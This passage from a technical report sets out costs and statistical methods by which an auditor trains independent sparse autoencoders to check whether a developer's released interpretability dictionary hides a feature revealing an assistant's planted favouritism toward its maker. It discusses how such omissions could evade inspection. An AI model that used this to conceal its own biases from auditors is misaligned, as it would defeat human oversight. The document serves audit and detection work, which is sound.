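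Google stored its activations so that its team could retrain SAEs whenever it wanted. It calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. An auditor who wants only one dictionary should probably use a buffer, but one who wants several for the same layer should buy disk storage.

### Rental prices

Chip rental prices vary with the source and the week. In mid-October, customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 by one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists $2.73 for an H100 and $1.35 for the older A100. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips, so prices may fall.

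At the highest of these H100 prices, the first dictionary would cost $72 instead of $60. The chip's actual speed matters more, because a poorly written program could easily run at a quarter of the assumed speed and raise the cost to about $240.

### What outside groups have spent

Several academic groups have published how long they took to train an SAE on one H100. *Aligned Training* (2026) used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained SAEs at several layers of a language model. Chanin also gives times for the SAEs in his study of benchmarks.

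| SAE | Tokens | Time on one H100 | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligned Training* | 50 million | 13 minutes | 230 million |
| Chanin, shorter runs | 300 million | 3 hours | 100 million |
| Chanin, longer runs | 1.5 billion | 12 hours | 125 million |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | 123 million | 3 hours | 41 million |
| The 27-billion-weight example | 500 million | 20 hours | 24 million |

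The example should run more slowly because its model is larger. If the 13 minutes apply to Gemma 2 2B, the formula implies that the same setup would process 22 to 27 million tokens an hour with the 27-billion-weight model, depending on the Gemma dictionary's size. The estimate of 24 million falls within that range.

Some runs take far more GPU time. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both used the same 80 GB of text, probably around 20 billion tokens, which explains most of the GPU time. But the SAE on the smaller model took three times as many hours, so an estimate based on arithmetic alone can be wrong by a factor of three or more. The SAE for a version of Qwen3-1.7B in *SAEPO* (2026) took only 8.1 GPU-hours.

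Hobbyists train dictionaries with even fewer resources. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* used about 50 million tokens and took around 4 hours on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. At the stated speed of 5,440 tokens a second, collecting the activations took about two and a half of those hours.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, the volunteer's suite for programming text, is the closest match to the example. Its model has the same width and number of layers as the example's, and each of its 64 SAEs has 40,960 features and was trained on 110 million tokens. The maker does not report the hardware or training time, but by the formula the whole suite would take about 16 hours on an H100 and cost about 50 dollars. The SAEs leave between 6 and 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

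An auditor can sometimes use an existing dictionary instead of training one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suite for three Qwen3 models that an outside group trained on public text with 14 Nvidia H20 chips. Another option for Qwen3-8B is *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, a single SAE with 65,536 features for layer 24. Alibaba's own suite covers some of the same models, so an auditor can search for a feature in dictionaries from different makers at almost no cost.

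Skilled labour will usually cost more than the chips. Two weeks of an engineer's time at 100 dollars an hour comes to 8,000 dollars, more than 100 times the cost of the example dictionary. Inexperience can also lead to mistakes that lower a dictionary's quality. A hobbyist who publishes as juiceb0xc0de trained SAEs for all 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B in about three hours on one rented card. Renaming the project during training accidentally caused a restart, which left one layer's SAE well below the standard of the others.

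### What makes the new dictionary independent

A new dictionary is a useful check on the developer's only if it doesn't repeat the developer's choices. The choice of training text matters most, because it determines which features the SAE can learn. Many outside groups use FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, which is convenient but poorly suited to studying shopping advice. *making an llm interpretability playground* describes a newcomer's first SAE, trained on 500 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Many of its features responded only to particular words, and the newcomer later called the choice of text a mistake. An auditor of a chat assistant could combine general web text with public user messages and have the assistant write the replies. Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as reading one, but chips do it less efficiently because the model generates tokens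 one at a time.

Choosing a new seed costs nothing. The auditor should record it before training starts, so nobody can accuse them of training several dictionaries and publishing the most incriminating one.

Auditors can use code from a public third-party library, such as the one He and colleagues published with Llama Scope. They should think before copying the developer's settings. For example, an auditor who followed Alibaba in leaving out extreme activations would train a dictionary that misses the same tokens as Alibaba's.

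The most tempting shortcut is to start from the developer's SAE instead of from random directions. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) takes released SAEs, replaces the function that sets how strongly each feature is active, and trains them further on 20.5 million tokens, about 4 per cent of the original amount. For Gemma 2 2B, this final training took about 22 minutes on an RTX 5090, another gaming card. Training on the same amount of text in the 27-billion-weight example would take about 50 minutes and cost 2.50 dollars.

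A dictionary initialised from the developer's starts with the developer's features, and each feature keeps its direction unless training on the new text changes it. If the developer's dictionary has no feature for favouring the maker, training on the new text has to create one. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million would appear about twice in 20.5 million tokens, compared with 50 times in 500 million.

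The features of the multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, for example, stayed fairly close to their starting directions. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the original features were good approximations for the new dictionaries. They may be right, but the features could also have stayed close because training put little pressure on them to change. An auditor can't tell which explanation is correct, so agreement between the developer's dictionary and one that started from it is weak evidence that either is complete.

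Starting from the developer's weights is still a sensible way to adapt a suite to a customised assistant if the auditor only wants to find suspicious features and will test those features on the model. For an independent check, using those weights saves less than 60 dollars but removes most of the independence.

### When the pretraining data are public

The pretraining text of Gemma, Qwen and Llama is private, so an auditor has to train the dictionary on other text and guess how often praise of the model's maker appeared in the pretraining text. If the auditor's dictionary differs from the developer's, the difference in text may be the reason.

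A few models are fully open. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models. Computation costs the same for these models, but the auditor can sample the model's training data and search it for the maker's name. If the auditor finds that a certain kind of praise occurs on one token in ten million, collecting 1,000 examples by random sampling would take 10 billion tokens and, for a model the size of the 27-billion-weight example, about 1,200 dollars. Pulling out the relevant documents and adding them to the dictionary's training text would be much cheaper.

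Public data also let an auditor test whether a feature is missing from a suite because of the text the developer chose. If the developer of a fully open model released a suite and named the sample of text used to train it, the auditor could train one dictionary on that sample and another on different text. If the feature appeared only in the second dictionary, that would suggest the choice of text was the cause, although the auditor would need to train with several seeds to rule out chance.

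### The largest open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are at least that big. But Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so $N$ in the formula is about 32 billion. With activations of width 7,168 and a dictionary of 114,688 features, 500 million tokens would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, only a quarter more than the 27-billion-weight example.

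Memory is the bigger obstacle, because the chips have to hold all trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 2 TB, which would fill 25 H100s or fit on eight of Nvidia's newer B300s. EconoTimes gives a price of $10.85 an hour for a B300, so eight cost about $87 an hour.

If each B300 sustained the speed assumed for the H100, one dictionary would take about 3 hours and cost 280 dollars. Large mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently, so a quarter of that speed may be more realistic, which would raise the cost to about 1,100 dollars. At that slower speed, a dictionary for a model with three times as many weights, both in total and used per token, would cost about 3,000 dollars.

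| Dictionaries for a trillion-weight model | Approximate cost in dollars | Activations to store |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 500 million tokens | 1,100 | 7 TB |
| All 61 layers, 500 million tokens | 10,000 | 440 TB |
| All layers at three sites, five L0 values, 8 billion tokens | 150,000 or more | 21,000 TB |

The last row describes a suite on the scale of the first Gemma Scope. Its price is based on training the SAEs on H100s at full speed, and excludes storage and the staff to manage it. Most outside groups couldn't afford this. A well-funded auditor could afford the second row, but might struggle to find 440 TB of fast storage. A small organisation could manage the first row if it can rent eight B300s at once and has someone who knows how to run such a large model on them.

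## Comparing a released dictionary with an independent one

Suppose the auditor trains a dictionary and finds a feature that is active when the assistant praises its developer's phone, and the developer's dictionary has no similar feature. The developer may have removed it. But two dictionaries that no one has altered also differ in many of their features, even when the same people train them on the same text, so the auditor first has to find out how much difference is normal.

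### Deciding whether two features match

To look for a feature's counterpart, researchers compute the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the other dictionary. They usually count 0.7 or more as a match. Two random directions almost never score that high. In Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016.

The simplest rule matches each feature to the nearest direction in the other dictionary, so several features can share one counterpart. The alternative is one-to-one assignment, which Balagansky and colleagues used to pair features across layers. Here, the assignment is the one with the highest average cosine similarity.

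Suppose the auditor's dictionary has separate features for the maker's phones and laptops, while the release has a single feature for the maker's products. That feature has a similarity of 0.80 to the phone feature and 0.75 to the laptop feature. The nearest-direction rule matches both of the auditor's features to it, but one-to-one assignment matches only the phone feature. The choice of rule rarely matters in practice because both rules pair most features the same way.

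### How much honest dictionaries differ

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared only if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two of about 131,000 for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

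Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72. An auditor could therefore find a clearly labelled feature that the release lacks, and a different random seed might be the only cause.

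In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often SAE features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and looked for every feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 chance of reappearing. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

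These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the criterion is looser. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and accepted the nearest one. They also studied a different part of a different model. In Gemma 2 2B, between 0.5 and 4.2 per cent of features were unstable, depending on layer and dictionary size. In GPT-2, longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

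Larger dictionaries may agree less with a retrained copy. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained three sizes of SAE with a new seed and paired the features one-to-one. The share of features with a match fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. But these SAEs were trained on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. An auditor of a chat assistant reads the residual stream at each token, and Peng and colleagues leave that case for later work. The largest SAE also had twice as many active features as the other two, so size may not explain the whole fall. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in Gemma 2 2B. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features halved the share of unstable features at layer 7 but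 quadrupled it at layer 18.

A feature's rarity has a clearer effect. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the features of SAEs for Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of about 0.80 for the TopK type. Features active on more than about 27,000 tokens per million averaged 0.96, while those active on fewer than 2.4 per million averaged 0.51. The overall average of 0.80 is close to a best case, because they picked the training settings that gave the most consistent features. A feature for favouritism could easily be among the rarest, which are the features an honest developer's dictionary is most likely to lack.

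### When the other dictionary spreads a feature over several others

A feature in the auditor's dictionary that has no match in the release may still be present there as a combination of features. Suppose the release has three orthogonal features, for the maker's name, for phones and for praise, and the auditor's dictionary has one feature that mixes them equally. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 0.58, so it counts as missing, but activating all three together reproduces it exactly.

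Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a large scale. The unstable features of one SAE rarely reappeared individually in another, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace, the set of directions that can be built by mixing them. When features in artificial data were confined to a small shared subspace, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but divided it up differently from one seed to the next.

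The auditor can therefore also check any feature that seems to be missing by trying to rebuild it from a few of the release's features. The number has to be small because a dictionary with more features than the activation has entries can usually rebuild any direction if it uses enough of them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses up to eight, adding at each step the feature that brings the total closest to the original feature's contribution.

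If a feature lies in the shared subspace, that is only weak evidence that the release covers it. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 activation dimensions. Even a random direction would have around 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace that large.

The unstable features also had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, yet removing them still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less. Many of the unstable features concerned only spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor". This is somewhat reassuring for users of a released suite, but these measurements are again averages over web text, which can hide a rare preference.

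### Similar directions with different effects

Two features that match in direction don't necessarily do the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions but never be active on the same text, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. It also proves that two features can always be active together but have directions at right angles.

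Li tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model's output. He used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP and trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings. He removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its partner from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. The test gave every feature a partner, however poor the match, so some pairs failed because the feature had no real counterpart.

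Running the rest of the model for every pair takes time, so Li also tried a cheaper test that compares what the two features add at the layer itself. The relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' strengths rise and fall together, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Predicting a pass whenever this error was 0.25 or less was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of the pairs on the first set of test images.

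The formula shows how lenient the usual threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a similarity of 0.7 can't reach that level, even if they are always active together. Li's results come from image models and may not carry over exactly, but an auditor should still compare the two features' strengths on real phone conversations before concluding that the release contains the auditor's feature.

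### Attempts to make training more repeatable

If every honest training run produced the same dictionary, any gap in a released one would be suspicious. Researchers have tried several ways to make runs produce more similar dictionaries, but each has a drawback for auditors.

One option is to use a different type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, only 0.3 per cent of features were unstable in SAEs with the older L1 penalty, with 62 features active per token. But these SAEs left 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for TopK with 64 active features. JumpReLU, the type that Google uses, came closer to combining stable features with low unexplained variance. With 58 active features, 3.4 per cent of its features were unstable and it left 11.6 per cent of the variance unexplained.

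Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training SAEs for Pythia-70M. By a strict criterion, the share of working features common to three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also disabled most features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 working in the SAE they examined most closely. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the dictionary's smaller effective size. That loss would make the dictionary unsuitable for an auditor looking for a rare preference, since the penalty probably disables weakly used features first.

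Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. A pooled dictionary would be a good standard for judging a release, but the selection discards features that appeared in only a few runs. The auditor should therefore use the full pool to examine the assistant and the recurring features only to examine the release.

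### A test for the released dictionary

The auditor can measure the normal amount of disagreement directly by training several dictionaries for the same layer. Once the activations are on disk, extra runs cost very little. The dictionaries should match the release in type, size and L0, use text as similar as possible, and have different seeds. The test then has four steps:

1. For each pair of the auditor's dictionaries, calculate the share of features that match.
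2. Calculate the same share between the release and each of the auditor's dictionaries.
3. Check whether the release disagrees with the auditor's dictionaries more than they disagree with one another.
4. List the features that recur in all the auditor's runs but have no match in the release, and read what they concern.

Suppose the auditor's dictionaries match one another on 64 per cent of features on average. A released dictionary that matches them on 62 per cent looks like another run of the same procedure, but one that matches them on 45 per cent probably differs in something other than the seed.

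The number of runs limits how surprising the third step can be. If the release really were just another run, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking by average agreement. With $k$ runs of the auditor's own, it would come last by chance with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With five runs, that is about 17 per cent. To get it down to 5 per cent, the auditor needs 19 runs.

Suvorikova and colleagues offer a finer measure for whole dictionaries. They weight each feature by its average squared strength, then calculate how far the weight must move, at minimum, to turn one dictionary's distribution into the other's. Features that are active on the same text count as close together. Their confidence intervals account for the limited number of documents but not for the choice of seeds. In one experiment, they tested whether dictionaries disagreed more on stories about families than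 on stories about animals. With five seeds, the uncertainty from the seeds was about twice that from the documents, so an auditor who computed only the document-based interval would be overconfident.

The result also depends on the text. In that experiment, disagreement between the same dictionaries was about 2.6 per cent higher on the family stories. The auditor should therefore run the comparison on phone conversations as well as on general text.

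Weakly used features contribute heavily to such totals. In three other small models, features that together carried only 10 per cent of the squared strength accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the measured difference. A large total may therefore come mostly from features with little influence on the model. Removing one feature from a dictionary of 65,536 would barely change any total, so a targeted omission can show up only in the list from the fourth step.

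### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 features recur in all the auditor's runs, and each has a probability of 0.95 of appearing in an honest release. The release will then lack about 500 of them. If the features are independent, the number missing will usually fall between 456 and 544 by chance alone. A developer who removed ten of these features would raise the expected number to about 510, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

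The subjects of the missing features are more informative. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 features concern the maker's products, and the actual release lacks five of them. An honest release would lack about one, and only about one honest release in 400 would lack five or more by chance.

The most important input to this calculation is the 0.95. The auditor should estimate it separately for common and rare features, by leaving out one run at a time and counting how many of the features shared by all the other runs also appear in the omitted one. If the features about the maker's products are rare and reappear with a probability of only 0.75, an honest developer's release would lack five of the 20 on average, and the gap that seemed suspicious would be ordinary.

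The auditor also has to choose the subject before reading the list, because someone who sorts the missing features into 400 subjects should expect about one gap this unlikely by chance. Features on the same subject are not really independent. If the developer's training text happened to contain few phone reviews, the release could lack many of the related features at once.

Features about a rival's products are a useful control for this last problem. If the release also lacks five of 20 equally common features about a rival's phones, the likely cause is a shortage of text about phones. If it lacks only one, the gap is specific to the developer and needs another explanation.

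### Other reasons for a gap

An auditor can rarely copy the developer's procedure exactly, and each departure lowers the agreement between the two dictionaries. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of changing L0, the number of active features per text. The middle column of this table gives the results of changing the seed, and the last column gives the results of retraining with an L0 of 128 instead of 32 (or 64 for the largest size).

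| Features in each dictionary | Matched after a change of seed | Matched after a change of L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% |

Different training text can have a larger effect. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text and found that they shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match. Since the training text of the Gemma and Qwen suites is private, auditors who train their own SAEs on those models should expect a similar mismatch with the released ones.

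The order of the training text is easier to overlook. To isolate the effect of the seed, both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov et al. trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. An auditor who does this will get dictionaries that agree with one another unusually well, and an honest release will look like an outlier. It is safer to give each run a different sample of text and to vary the uncertain settings, such as L0, within a plausible range. The auditor's runs will then differ from one another for some of the same reasons that the release differs from them.

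Differences in size matter less if the auditor looks for the smaller dictionary's features in the larger one. In the Gemini experiments, about 73 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. An auditor who can't train a dictionary as large as the released one can therefore train a smaller one and check how many of its features appear in the release. The reverse check would mostly measure the difference in size.

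### What the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 offer

An auditor of a Gemma 3 model can use the extra-seed SAEs from McDougall and colleagues, which cover four layers of each model, to see how much the results of Google's own procedure vary between seeds. The auditor can also check whether a feature in the main SAE appears in the extra ones. Neither comparison requires training a new SAE.

Google's SAEs trained with different seeds are more useful alongside the auditor's own runs. Suppose Google's SAEs match one another on 70 per cent of features and the auditor's match one another on 68 per cent, but a Google SAE and an auditor's SAE match on only 50 per cent. The seed can't explain the lower figure, because the SAEs within each group also differ in seed, so the cause must lie in the training text or procedure. The auditor can then look for features that appear in all of the auditor's SAEs and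 in none of Google's.

Comparing SAEs from the extra seeds can't show that the suite is complete. Google trained all of them on the same kind of text, so a subject poorly covered in that text would probably be missing from every one. A developer who wanted to hide a feature could also remove it from each. The original Gemma Scope doesn't allow even this comparison, since all its SAEs share one seed.

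### Comparing the results of audits

The auditor can avoid matching features between the two dictionaries by comparing what they can find with each one. The auditor runs the same search with each dictionary on copies of the model with a planted preference for the developer, without knowing which copies are which. It doesn't matter whether one dictionary uses a single feature for the preference and the other uses three, as long as the search succeeds.

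Only the copies on which the two dictionaries give different results help to compare them. Suppose there are nine of these, and the auditor can find the preference with the independent dictionary in eight and with the released one in the other. If the dictionaries were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the independent one would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The auditor should repeat the comparison with copies that favour a rival, in case the independent dictionary is better at everything.

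Comparing scores on standard benchmarks would take less work, but Chanin found that those benchmarks are noisy and can produce misleading rankings. Planted behaviours are also an imperfect test, because they may be easier to find than natural ones.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

If the two dictionaries agree, deliberate removal is less likely, and how much less depends on how good the comparison is. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 assistants are partial, and the auditor thinks there is an even chance that a developer with something to hide would remove the feature that would reveal it. A clean reading of the release leaves 9,775 assistants, 275 of them partial. Of those 275, the developer removed the feature in 250, and the suite missed it by accident in 25.

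Suppose a comparison with independent dictionaries detects 80 per cent of removals and wrongly casts doubt on 5 per cent of suites with nothing removed. About 74 partial assistants and 9,025 impartial ones would pass both the reading and the comparison, so the probability of favouritism would fall from 2.8 to 0.8 per cent. If the comparison detected only 20 per cent of removals, the probability would fall only to 2.4 per cent. The lower detection rate is realistic if the auditor's dictionaries were trained on little text about phones, because they would probably lack the feature too.

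If the overall figures disagree, the auditor should look for the cause but conclude little else from the disagreement. If the features missing from the release concern many unrelated subjects, the auditor can still use the release to find suspicious features, but should give less weight to a search that finds none. If the missing features concern the subject of the audit, the auditor should use the independent dictionaries for that subject instead of the release.

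The auditor can also test each missing feature on the assistant. If one passes the suppression test, the auditor has evidence of favouritism, regardless of why the feature is missing from the release.

An accusation of deliberate omission needs much more evidence. The gap would have to be specific to the developer, larger than the normal variation for equally rare features, and still present when the auditor's training text and settings resemble the developer's. Even then, if the developer's training text is private, the gap could have an innocent explanation in that text. The developer could help settle the question by training a new dictionary on the original text, with a seed the auditor chooses, and letting the auditor watch the run.
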